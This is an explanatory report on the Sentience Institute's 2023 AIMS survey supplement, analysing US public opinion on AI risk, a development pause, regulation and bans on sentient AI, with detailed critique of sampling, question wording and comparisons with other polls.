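# The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey supplement on AI risk, pauses and bans on sentient AI

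## Why the survey was run and how it worked

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a repeated poll of US adults about artificial intelligence, especially AI that might one day be able to feel. The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit, has run it since 2021. Between May and July 2023, it added a one-time supplement in which 1,099 people answered 111 questions about the risks of AI, a pause in its development, government regulation, and bans on AI that is sentient or smarter than humans. Janet Pauketat, Justin Bullock and Jacy Reese Anthis wrote the report on the results.

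The supplement is best known for finding majority support for a pause and for a ban on sentient AI. How much that support means depends on whom the Institute asked, what it told them beforehand, and how it calculated percentages from their answers.

### The Institute and the AIMS series

The Sentience Institute calls itself a think tank working for "a better future for all sentient life" in *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, a press release on its 2021 and 2023 results. It has also surveyed Americans about animal farming, and its staff have argued in the newspaper The Hill for an AI rights movement. So the Institute has a position on some of the things it asks about. It publishes its questionnaires, data and analysis code, so outsiders can check its work.

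Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) designed the first survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, as a baseline for tracking opinion over time. They also wanted to compare concern for AI with concern for animals and the environment, and to test their own predictions. They thought that if the public turned out to be much more hostile to AI rights than they expected, the Institute should perhaps put more effort into finding out why. The second survey, published under the same title (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), repeated the questionnaire with one small change of wording. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported the third wave, from late 2024.

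| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 main survey | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 | 942 | ±3.2 points |
| 2023 main survey | Apr–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 | ±2.9 points |
| 2023 supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 | ±3.0 points |
| 2024 main survey | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 | ±3.1 points |

The supplement and the 2024 main survey both happened to have 1,099 respondents, so the sample size does not identify the wave. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives the supplement's dates as May to July 2023, while the press release gives June to July.

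### What prompted a supplement

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. Scientists and philosophers generally disagreed with Lemoine, but his claim drew public attention to the possibility of sentient AI. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by February 2023, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. Other large companies hurried to release rivals. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February, and Google launched Bard in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

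Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter received more than 33,700 signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that the letter understated the problem, because he expected a too-powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. At the end of May, around the time data collection for the supplement began, the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement, which many prominent researchers signed.

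The 2021 AIMS questionnaire was poorly suited to this debate because only a few of its items deal with AI as a threat. Most concern the treatment of sentient AIs, such as whether they deserve respect, whether re-programming them without their consent is wrong, and whether the respondent would join a demonstration on their behalf. Rewriting the questionnaire would have undermined the comparison with 2021, so a separate one was the natural way to ask about the news.

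Bullock and colleagues trace the new item on human extinction to the public debate of 2023, and to Yudkowsky in particular. They took three other items, on harm to oneself, to people in the USA and to future generations, from research on how people perceive climate change. The questions on slowdowns and bans draw partly on the same debate and partly on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2021 called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of conscious experience in machines, because he worried that such machines might suffer. Respondents who supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023 may have shared Metzinger's concern, Yudkowsky's, or neither.

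### Finding and weighting the sample

The Institute recruited respondents online through the polling company Ipsos and its iSay panel, and through Dynata, Disqo and other panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. Recruitment followed targets for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income, based on 2021 estimates from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The researchers excluded anyone who had taken part in AIMS before, so the supplement and the 2023 main survey have no respondents in common, and individuals' answers can't be compared across the two. The questionnaire also contained an attention check, a question meant to catch people who are clicking without reading.

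The raw sample was close to its targets. Women made up 51.7% of respondents, compared with 51.2% of the population, and people without a high school diploma made up 10.3%, compared with 10.4%. Even the larger differences were small: 12.3% of respondents had household incomes below $25,000 (the target was 10.7%), and 18.7% had some college but no degree (the target was 20.6%).

Weighting removes the remaining gaps by counting the answers of under-represented people slightly more and those of over-represented people slightly less. Unequal weights also make the results noisier, as if the pollster had interviewed fewer people. The "effective sample" is that smaller number of people. In the supplement it is 1,082, only 17 below the actual number of respondents, because the answers needed little weighting. The 2021 main survey needed heavier weighting, which reduced its 1,232 respondents to an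 effective sample of 942.

The margin of error follows from the effective sample. For a result near 50%, where chance has the most room, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,082) ≈ 0.030,

or about three percentage points either way. A comparison between two surveys carries the error of both. The difference between a percentage in the supplement and one in the 2023 main survey has a margin of roughly √(3.0² + 2.9²), which is 4.2 points, so smaller gaps between them may be nothing but luck.

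The three-point margin of error assumes a random sample of the population, but the survey used a panel of volunteers. The census targets do not include politics, religion or interest in technology, and people who join survey panels may differ from the general population in other ways that the census does not measure. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues compared two samples and found different attitudes to AI even after controlling for demographics, which suggests that such differences could affect the results. The uncertainty in any figure from the supplement is therefore at least three points.

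The researchers preregistered each wave, publishing the design before they collected the data, and Pauketat and Anthis did the same for the supplement. This guards the headline percentages against researchers choosing their questions or method of analysis after seeing which choice gives the most striking result. Bullock and colleagues later used the supplement to test eight hypotheses about how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowdowns and bans. They acknowledge that they did not preregister these hypotheses, so their regressions are best read as exploration of an existing dataset.

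### Question order and definitions

In the supplement, respondents answered the questions on risk and safety before the questions on moral concern for AI. The main survey is about sentient AI, and it begins with two blocks in random order, one on the moral consideration of AIs and the other on their place in society. Someone who has just thought about human extinction comes to a question about AI welfare in a different frame of mind from someone who has just considered whether torturing a sentient robot is wrong. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the supplement's focus on risk and safety may have steered people in particular directions. Because everyone went through the sections in the same order, the supplement cannot show how large that effect was.

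The researchers told respondents that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". This fairly narrow definition does not require self-awareness or intelligence, so a mouse would presumably qualify.

Many of the questions used a much wider term, "robots/AIs", which covered "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a body, existing now or in the future. Its examples were robots, problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. Read literally, a ban on sentience in "robots/AIs" would forbid a conscious digital copy of a person as well as a chatbot with feelings. Nobody knows which of these cases respondents to the supplement had in mind, but the 2021 main survey gives some reason to think that people distinguish between them. In that survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that exact digital copies of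 human brains drew more moral concern than other kinds of AI.

The survey did not define three other terms: artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence. Specialists roughly use the first for AI with broad rather than narrow abilities, the second for AI that matches people, and the third for AI that far surpasses them. The Sentience Institute left the terms undefined on purpose, because experts had not agreed on definitions and because it wanted to record how the public understood the words, as a baseline for later years. Answers about AGI therefore depend partly on what respondents took the term to mean. The median respondent expected AGI within two years but human-level AI only in five, which would make sense if many people thought "general" described a modest achievement.

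The wording also varies between items, which refer to "AI", "AI systems", "robots/AIs", "chatbots" or "LLMs" (large language models). Bullock and colleagues consider this a strength, because a result that holds across several wordings does not depend on any one of them. That is true of broad patterns, but the variety makes it harder to compare two individual items, because a difference of a few points may be due to the term used.

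### Two ways of counting

In much of the supplement, people marked how far they agreed with statements, such as one supporting a worldwide ban on developing sentient robots/AIs. They could choose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion". The published percentage is the share of people who somewhat agreed, agreed or strongly agreed, excluding those who chose "no opinion".

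When four raters on the team predicted the results of the 2021 main survey, two took "agreement" to include "somewhat agree" and two did not.

In the supplement, the agreement share for the ban on sentient AI was 69.5%, which the Institute has rounded both to 69% and to 70%. Suppose 15% of the 1,099 respondents had no opinion. Excluding those 165 or so people would leave 934, of whom 649 agree. Those 649 are 69.5% of the people with an opinion but only 59% of everyone asked, so a headline could report either "seven in ten Americans" or "59% of Americans". Another 26% of everyone asked would be against the ban. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one, and support would fall below half of the whole sample only if more than 28% had no opinion.

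The 15% comes from the 2021 main survey, where an average of 14.94% of respondents chose "no opinion" on three items about bans on AI-enhanced humans, robot–human hybrids and sentience in AIs. The share may have been higher or lower in the supplement. It also varies by subject, so no single correction fits every question. In the 2021 main survey, it averaged 10.78% on items about AI as a threat and 18.29% on items about supporting and campaigning for sentient AIs. Readers can calculate the exact figure for any item from the raw answers, which Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have made public in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

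The questions on the six-month pause and the pace of AI development had no agree/disagree scale, and their percentages count everyone, including those who were unsure. The 69% who supported a pause are therefore 69% of all respondents, which is a stronger result than the nearly identical figure for a ban on sentient AI, which excludes people with no opinion. On pace, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought it was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were not sure. Excluding the unsure would raise "too fast" to about 60%.

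The averages need explaining because respondents saw six graded answers, but Bullock and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 7. They probably followed the 2021 main survey, in which the researchers numbered the three kinds of disagreement 1 to 3 and the three kinds of agreement 5 to 7, and scored "no opinion" as 4, the midpoint. Bullock and colleagues do not say this about the agree/disagree items in the supplement, but their regressions include 1,098 of the 1,099 respondents, which would hardly be possible if they had excluded everyone without an opinion. They also state that they scored "not sure" as 4 on the yes-or-no questions.

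So the supplement's average support for a ban on sentient AI, 4.82 out of 7, almost certainly includes the people whom the 69.5% leaves out. In the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues defend using the midpoint for these people by arguing that dropping them would weaken the analysis, and could bias it if they differ from everyone else. Leaving them out of the agreement percentages could bias those figures for the same reason.

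## What people said about risk, a pause and regulation

About half of the supplement's respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and around seven in ten supported slowing it down in some way. Smaller majorities supported banning the most powerful systems outright. Most of the figures below come from a paper by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) that combines the supplement with the main surveys of 2021 and 2023. The last column shows whether each percentage counts all respondents or only those with an opinion.

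| Question | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI development | 48.9% too fast, 30.0% fine, 18.6% not sure, 2.5% too slow | Everyone |
| Six-month pause, with the signatories' case | 69.1% support | Everyone |
| Six-month pause, with the critics' case | 65.9% support | Everyone |
| Public campaigns to slow AI | 71.3% support | Opinion only |
| Government regulation that slows AI | 71.0% support | Opinion only |
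| Ban on AGI that is smarter than humans | 62.9% support | Opinion only |
| Global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64.4% support | Opinion only |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% agree | Opinion only |
| Humanity will control powerful AI | 57.2% agree | Opinion only |
| Trust developers to put safety over profits | 23% yes | Everyone |
| Trust developers to control their systems | 27% yes | Everyone |

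Many more people supported a pause than thought AI was moving too fast, so at least 20% of respondents supported a pause without calling the pace too fast. Most of them may have come from the 18.6% who were unsure about the pace, since someone who doesn't know whether AI is moving too fast has some reason to want a delay. But even if every unsure person supported a pause, a few supporters must have thought the pace was fine or too slow. Some of the support for a pause was therefore probably mild.

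The averages also look milder than the percentages. On the seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree", Bullock and colleagues give 4.88 for public campaigns and 4.90 for regulation, compared with 4.66 for the AGI ban and 4.64 for the data-centre ban. The average response was slightly in favour of all four. The gap between slowing and banning is small, given how much more drastic it would be to outlaw large data centres worldwide than to run a publicity campaign. Many respondents may have been expressing general wariness of AI without weighing each policy separately.

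### Did people mean it when they supported regulation?

The supplement included one statement supporting government regulation that slows AI and another opposing it. Among respondents, 71% agreed with the supporting statement and 37% agreed with the opposing one. The same people must have answered both, because Bullock and colleagues averaged each person's two answers (after reversing the scores for the second).

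Those figures add up to 108%. If roughly the same people had an opinion on both statements, at least 8% of them agreed with both, even though the statements contradict each other. The share is higher if anyone disagreed with both. The likely cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, although reading too quickly to notice the word "oppose" would produce the same pattern.

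The two statements give a range for the real level of support. The supporting statement puts it at 71%. The opposing statement puts it at 63%, the share who did not agree that they opposed regulation. If acquiescence raised agreement with both statements by the same amount, *a*, and real support is *s*, then

*s* + *a* = 71 and (100 − *s*) + *a* = 37,

which gives *a* = 4 and *s* = 67. The averages show a similar pattern. Perfectly consistent answers to the two statements would sum to 8 on the seven-point scale, but the averages of 4.90 and 3.40 sum to 8.30.

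Most people with an opinion supported regulation that slows AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found majority support for regulation, though its question had a different format and was not specifically about slowing AI down. In April 2023 it asked US adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. It estimated that 70% of the public would answer yes, 21% no, and 9% that they did not know. The level of support is uncertain, because a Monmouth University poll that January had found only 55% in favour and 41% against on a very similar question.

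The evidence of support for the bans is weaker, because the published results include no opposing statement to check it against. If acquiescence added four points to these results too, actual support for banning smarter-than-human AGI would be about 59% of people with an opinion. If 15% of respondents had no opinion, as on similar items in the 2021 main survey, that would be half of everyone asked. Acquiescence could also be greater on a subject like data centres, which few people had thought about in 2023.

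### The six-month pause

The supplement's question about a pause came from the polling company YouGov. On 3 April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% were in favour, 41% of them strongly, and 13% were against. Support was almost the same in the supplement, at 69.1%, among different respondents surveyed a month or more later.

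This wording gives only one side of the argument. When the supplement presented the critics' case, support was 65.9%, or 3.2 points lower. How to interpret this gap depends on whether the same people saw both versions. Anthis and colleagues say they did not systematically vary how they framed their questions, which suggests that everyone saw both. In that case, some people may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, and the real effect of the critics' case could be larger than 3.2 points. If they instead split the sample at random, each half would have a margin of error of about four points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

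YouGov ran a better-controlled test between 7 and 11 April, after readers criticised its first poll. It randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the wording.

| Poll | What respondents read about the pause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Signatories' case | 69% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | No arguments | 57% |
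| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Signatories' case | 61% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Both sides | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Both sides, with a neutral answer available | 51% |
| Supplement, May–July 2023 | Signatories' case | 69.1% |
| Supplement, May–July 2023 | Critics' case | 65.9% |

About 333 people saw each wording in the second YouGov poll, which gives each result a margin of error of roughly five points, so the three results are indistinguishable. Support differed more between the two YouGov polls, where identical wording drew 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later. Support was lower in the second poll even though it asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction, which one might expect to raise support. Perhaps the letter was no longer fresh in people's minds, or the two polls attracted different kinds of respondent.

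Rethink Priorities found the lowest support. It told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added that others disagreed. It also offered a neutral option, which an estimated 20% of the public would have chosen, while 25% would have opposed the pause. Among people who took a side, support was 67%, compared with 72–76% in the second YouGov poll and 84% in the first. The neutral option probably explains much of the gap in the table. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all these YouGov and Rethink Priorities results, but estimates of the share of Americans who supported a pause ranged from half to nearly 70%, depending on who asked and how.

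### Human extinction

Nearly half of people with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will control powerful AI, so at least about 5% must have agreed with both. The two answers can be consistent, since people could keep control of a powerful AI and use it to kill everyone, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, is a simpler explanation for at least some of them.

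The average answer on extinction was 3.86 out of 7, slightly on the disagreeing side of neutral. Respondents agreed more that AI might do lesser harm, particularly to other people, with averages of 4.39 for harm to oneself, 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 5.07 for harm to future generations. For these three questions, respondents only had to agree that robots or AIs "may be harmful", which is much easier than agreeing that extinction is likely.

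In response to a separate question, 51.5% of people said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. YouGov had found 46% when it asked the same question on 3 April. The difference is too large for sampling error alone to explain. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between the two surveys, which may have raised concern. The supplement's many other questions about risk may also have raised it.

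The second YouGov poll gives some idea of how question order affects these answers. Critics of the first poll thought it had primed people by asking about superhuman intelligence and the pause before extinction. In the second, YouGov removed the question about superhuman intelligence, moved the one about the pause later, and added eight other possible causes of extinction. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. Again, 46% of people were concerned about AI.

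In that poll, however, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction caused by AI. This is odd, because anyone worried about AI causing human extinction should also be worried about human extinction. Naming a cause seems to make people more concerned, which is a reason to be careful with any poll that names only one cause.

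People also feared AI less than some other dangers. It came fifth of the nine causes YouGov listed, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause, and estimated that 4% of US adults would choose AI and 42% nuclear war.

The 4% figure is compatible with the supplement's 47.9%, because the question allowed only one answer and someone who considered extinction from AI likely could still think nuclear war likelier. Another part of the Rethink Priorities poll, which set time limits, is harder to reconcile with the 47.9%. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The supplement's statement had no time limit, so people could agree while thinking of a very distant future. Rethink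 Priorities also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The 47.9% therefore probably included many people who accepted extinction as a possibility when a survey raised it, but seldom thought about it otherwise.

### Trust in developers and governments

The supplement asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety over profits. According to the Sentience Institute, 23% did, 49% did not and 29% were not sure. It also asked whether the creators of an AI could control all its current and future versions. The Institute's summary gives 27% yes, 27% not sure and 26% no, which adds up to only 80%.

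The 26% is almost certainly a misprint for 46%. Bullock and colleagues combined the two questions with a third item, on trust in companies, into an index with an average of 3.34. The other two items average 3.19 and 3.42, so the question about control must average about 3.41. They scored "yes" as 7, "not sure" as 4 and "no" as 1. On that scoring, 27% yes, 27% not sure and 46% no gives 3.43, which fits. (Their own table lists 4.84 for this question, but that is the figure for a question about government power, apparently copied into the wrong row.)

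With 46% answering no, distrust clearly outweighed trust on both questions. Only 27% trusted developers to control their systems, though 57.2% agreed that humanity will control powerful AI. Part of the difference arises because the 27% is a share of all respondents, including those who were unsure. Without them it would be 37%. The question about developers also set a higher bar by covering every future version of a system, and people may expect governments or other researchers to step in where a company fails.

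Yet people trusted governments even less than companies. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in governments as a part of the AI system averaged 3.09, and trust in companies averaged 3.42. Respondents leaned towards agreeing that governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively, with an average of 4.79. They seem to have thought governments capable of regulating AI without much trusting them, so support for regulation may not reflect trust in governments.

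### How soon people expected advanced AI

The median guesses put AGI two years away, and human-level AI and superintelligence each five years away. In 2023, 34% said AGI already existed, 23% said human-level AI did, and 24% said superintelligence did. For each of the three, only 2–4% said it would never exist, and the medians exclude these people.

Five years from 2023 is 2028, close to some expert forecasts made in late 2026. Nextgov/FCW (November 2026) reported in "'I was seriously wrong'" that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

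This is weak evidence of public foresight. About a quarter of respondents wrongly thought superintelligence already existed in 2023, and their answers presumably counted as zero years and pulled the median down. Among those who thought it was still to come, the median would be five years or later, possibly much later. The survey also didn't define superintelligence, so respondents may not have been predicting what Sentinel and the AI Futures Project predict now.

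Respondents may have said five years as a convenient way to say "soon". In the 2023 main survey, a different group gave the same median for sentient AI, which is distinct from both human-level AI and superintelligence. The public's guess matches some experts' forecasts, but it can't yet be checked against events because 2028 has not arrived.

### Opinion since 2023

More recent polling shows that many Americans are wary of AI, but gives little indication of whether they still want a pause. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025. Of these, 36% thought the drawbacks of AI for society outweighed its benefits, and 25% thought the reverse. Asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% included robots or AI and 55% included nuclear war. None of the 11 questions YouGov published from that survey is about slowing AI down or prohibiting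 superintelligence.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. A Monmouth poll that January had found only 9% expecting more good than harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have suggested something more frightening, and it offered fewer answers to choose from. Because these two polls differed by 39 points within three months, the fall from 48% to 25% in 2025, on a differently worded question, is not evidence of a trend.

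## Support for banning sentient AI, and concern for its welfare

In *Artificial suffering*, Thomas Metzinger (2021) proposed a worldwide ban until 2050, for the sake of the machines, on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. The words "knowingly risks" would extend the ban to a laboratory with other goals if its staff had reason to think their system might become conscious. Metzinger meant the rules to become more precise as evidence came in.

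Thomas Metzinger fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning conscious suffering in future machines on a huge scale, according to a critical summary called *The problem of artificial suffering*. In the Sentience Institute's interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he argued that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should err on the side of caution. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument unsound as formulated because it rests on a category error, treating one kind of thing as if it were another.

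The Sentience Institute asked AIMS respondents whether they agreed with a one-sentence statement supporting a global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs. The statement included no end date or reasons for the ban, so majority agreement doesn't show that the public shares Metzinger's concern.

### The ban in four surveys

| Survey | Main subject of the questionnaire | Support for the ban (people with an opinion) |
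|---|---|---|
| 2021 main survey | Treatment of sentient AI | 57.7% |
| 2023 main survey | Treatment of sentient AI | 61.5% |
| 2023 supplement | Risk, safety and regulation | 69.5% |
| 2024 main survey | Treatment of sentient AI | 66% |

Support for the ban in the main surveys rose by 3.8 points between 2021 and 2023, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Pauketat and colleagues made 93 comparisons between those two surveys. Four or five would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if opinion had not changed, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. Nine changes passed it, but the rise in support for the ban did not. By late 2024, however, support was about eight points higher than in 2021, more than chance can easily explain, so it probably did rise over those three years.

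The supplement stands out from this gradual rise because its figure is eight points higher than that of the 2023 main survey, which ended around the time the supplement began. The margin of error on the difference is about four points. If the two groups held the same views, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of surveys.

The later date explains little of the gap if opinion was changing steadily. Support in the main surveys grew by about a quarter of a percentage point per month, so a month or two would add half a point at most. A sudden jump is possible, perhaps after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. A lasting jump would also fit the 2024 result, because 66% and 69.5% are within sampling error of each other. But support for a six-month pause was the same in the supplement as in YouGov's early April poll, and it would probably have been higher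 if the public had suddenly become much warier of AI.

The likelier explanation is context. People were asked about the ban alongside questions on the dangers of AI in the supplement, and alongside statements about protecting sentient AIs in the main survey. It is unknown how many of the eight points this accounts for.

All four percentages exclude people with no opinion. In 2021, 16.9% of respondents had no opinion on the ban, according to *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022). Counting them lowers support from 57.7% to 48% of all respondents, which is less than a majority, with 35% opposed.

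### What forecasters expected

Even 48% would have surprised most people who tried to predict the result. In March 2022, before publishing the data, the Institute asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict the answers to five of the 2021 questions. Between 30 and 47 people made a forecast for each question.

| 2021 main survey question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 24.4% | 57.7% |
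| Supports legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 3.7% | 30.3% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| AI could ever be sentient ("yes") | 38.6% | 34.8% |

The forecasters did well on the last two questions and badly on the first three. On the ban, the middle half of the 35 forecasts fell between 13% and 38%. The forecasters may have misjudged the public, as people who follow AI closely might.

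But the result on AI welfare is hard to take at face value. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, three in ten people with an opinion agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs was among the most important social issues in the world. Many of them had probably never thought about it and agreed because the statement sounded kind or reasonable. The same tendency to agree would inflate support for the ban. But it can hardly explain the whole 33-point forecasting error, because the statement about future generations had the same format and agreement with it was close to the forecast.

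### A different panel gives a lower figure

In late 2024 the Institute ran the main survey on its usual census-matched sample of 1,099 people and on 1,510 people recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a platform many researchers use to find participants. Pauketat and colleagues found 66% support for the ban on sentient AI in the usual sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. The nine-point gap is about twice the margin of error.

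The Prolific respondents were more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the usual sample. Of the Prolific respondents, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample, and 11% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 17%. These differences might explain the gap, and a researcher might be able to correct for them.

The researchers checked this with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups' averages comes from their different make-up (one group being more liberal, say) and how much remains after accounting for that. They applied it to the "caution" index, which averages each person's answers about banning AI-enhanced humans, robot–human hybrids and sentience in AI. The average was 4.82 in the usual sample and 4.51 on Prolific, a gap of 0.31 on the seven-point scale.

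Exposure to AI through news, films and similar material accounted for 22.4% of that gap. People with more exposure tended to be less cautious, and Prolific had more of them. Other characteristics, such as income, had the opposite effect. Together, the measured characteristics explained only 7.6% of the gap, or about 0.02 points. The other 92.4% came from something the researchers hadn't measured.

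The supplement also relied on volunteer panels. It set recruitment targets for education and income, so it represents the country better than a Prolific sample would, but two panels can differ by nine points in support for the ban for reasons nobody has identified.

### Concern for the welfare of AI

Anthis and colleagues report results from the supplement's questions about how people should treat AI. Of those with an opinion, 67.9% agreed with avoiding unnecessary suffering in large language models if these systems could suffer. Support was lower for stronger commitments, with 50.4% agreeing with respecting the models' personhood and 39.4% supporting a bill of rights for sentient AI. Avoiding unnecessary suffering is a small commitment, yet about a third of people with an opinion did not agree with it.

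Pauketat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2021 main survey. About three-quarters of people thought sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.25% thought they deserve a place in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. People were more willing to have governments and companies fund research that protects sentient AIs than to join a demonstration themselves.

Concern also depends on whether the question contains the word "sentient". In the supplement, which left the word out, 26.8% supported legal rights for robots/AIs and 60.7% agreed that torturing them is wrong. In the 2023 main survey, which included it, the figures were 37.7% and about 76%. This suggests that people care more about a machine that can feel. That distinction would be sensible, since someone who thinks a robot feels nothing has little reason to object to its "torture".

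The two wordings went to different people, and the supplement's respondents answered these questions after the ones on risk, which may have lowered their sympathy. If that lowered concern by eight points, the same amount by which support for the ban was higher in the supplement than in the main survey, the word "sentient" would account for only about three of the 11 points on legal rights and seven of the 15 on torture. The word's actual share is unknown, but a single survey that randomly assigned respondents to one wording or the other could measure it.

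### Why people support the ban

Anthis and colleagues found two clusters of correlated answers in the AIMS data. One consists of caution (support for the three bans) and perceived threat, so people who wanted bans also tended to see AI as dangerous. The other consists of measures of moral concern for AI. People who scored high on the first cluster tended to score lower on the second. If most supporters of the ban shared Metzinger's reasons, they should instead care more than other people about the welfare of AI. Fear of AI therefore looks like a more common motive than sympathy for it.

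The 2021 data are less clear. Caution correlated with perceived threat but not with moral consideration of sentient AIs. Cautious respondents did expect AI welfare to matter less in the future, and they saw less need to campaign for it.

Two other results from 2021 fit poorly with Metzinger's motive. Support was stronger for banning the development of sentient AI than for banning the use of sentient AIs for labour without their consent, although someone who wanted to protect AIs would presumably favour both. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may not have seen how "consent" applies to a machine. People were also more cautious if those close to them thought that AIs cannot have feelings. This would be odd if their caution came from worry about machines' feelings, but the researchers measured this belief with a single question and did not think the result was clear enough to interpret.

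These correlations cannot show why people support the ban. Two of the three items in the caution index are about altered humans and hybrids, so people can score high because they are uneasy about tampering with the human body. The correlations could also hide a minority's motives. If a quarter of the ban's supporters wanted to spare machines from suffering and the rest were afraid of them, caution could still correlate with lower moral concern overall.

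In the supplement, 69.5% backed the ban and 67.9% wanted to avoid unnecessary suffering in language models. If roughly the same people had opinions on both, at least 37% agreed with both, so more than half of the ban's supporters also wanted to avoid such suffering. They may have held Metzinger's view, or they may have feared sentient AI and also disliked cruelty. Asking supporters for their main reason would separate the two groups.

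In their report on the 2023 main survey, Pauketat and colleagues raise the related worry that attention to the risks of AI may reduce moral consideration for future AIs. Between 2021 and 2023, perceived threat rose significantly, while support for welfare protections fell slightly but not significantly. Concern for one kind of AI, animal-like companion robots, rose significantly. The lower sympathy in the supplement also fits their idea, but the missing word "sentient" could explain it just as well. The trade-off is a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence for it so far.

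### Would support survive an argument?

The Sentience Institute had found surprising support for a drastic ban once before, using a method much like that of AIMS. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported that 47.4% of US adults with an opinion wanted to ban slaughterhouses, while the Institute had predicted between 15% and 42%.

In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. On those figures, about 95% of the people who wanted to ban slaughterhouses must also have held this view. The two positions are very hard to reconcile, because a ban would leave most Americans with little or no meat to eat.

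One explanation is that people had not thought through what a ban would mean. Norwood and Murray repeated the question in 2018, then asked those who agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat. More than a quarter said no, even though saying yes would have been less embarrassing. Excluding them reduced support from 47% to 34%.

In 2022 Rethink Priorities tried a different question, described in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Respondents read a definition of slaughterhouses and a short case for and against banning them, then chose "support", "oppose" or "don't know". Support was 20.4% in one group and 7.9% in a second, whose members also had to explain their answer. Each group had only 350 people and the margins of error were wide, but a survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answer, found 15.7% in support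 and 67.7% opposed. The Institute's 2017 figure for support, recalculated to include people with no opinion, is 43%.

Only part of that drop comes from the arguments. Rethink Priorities recruited on Prolific, where support for the ban on sentient AI was nine points lower than in the Institute's usual sample. It also argued for the ban on the uncompromising ground that killing animals is wrong, and a milder argument might have persuaded more people. Still, a nine-point correction would raise 20.4% only to about 29%, well below 43%.

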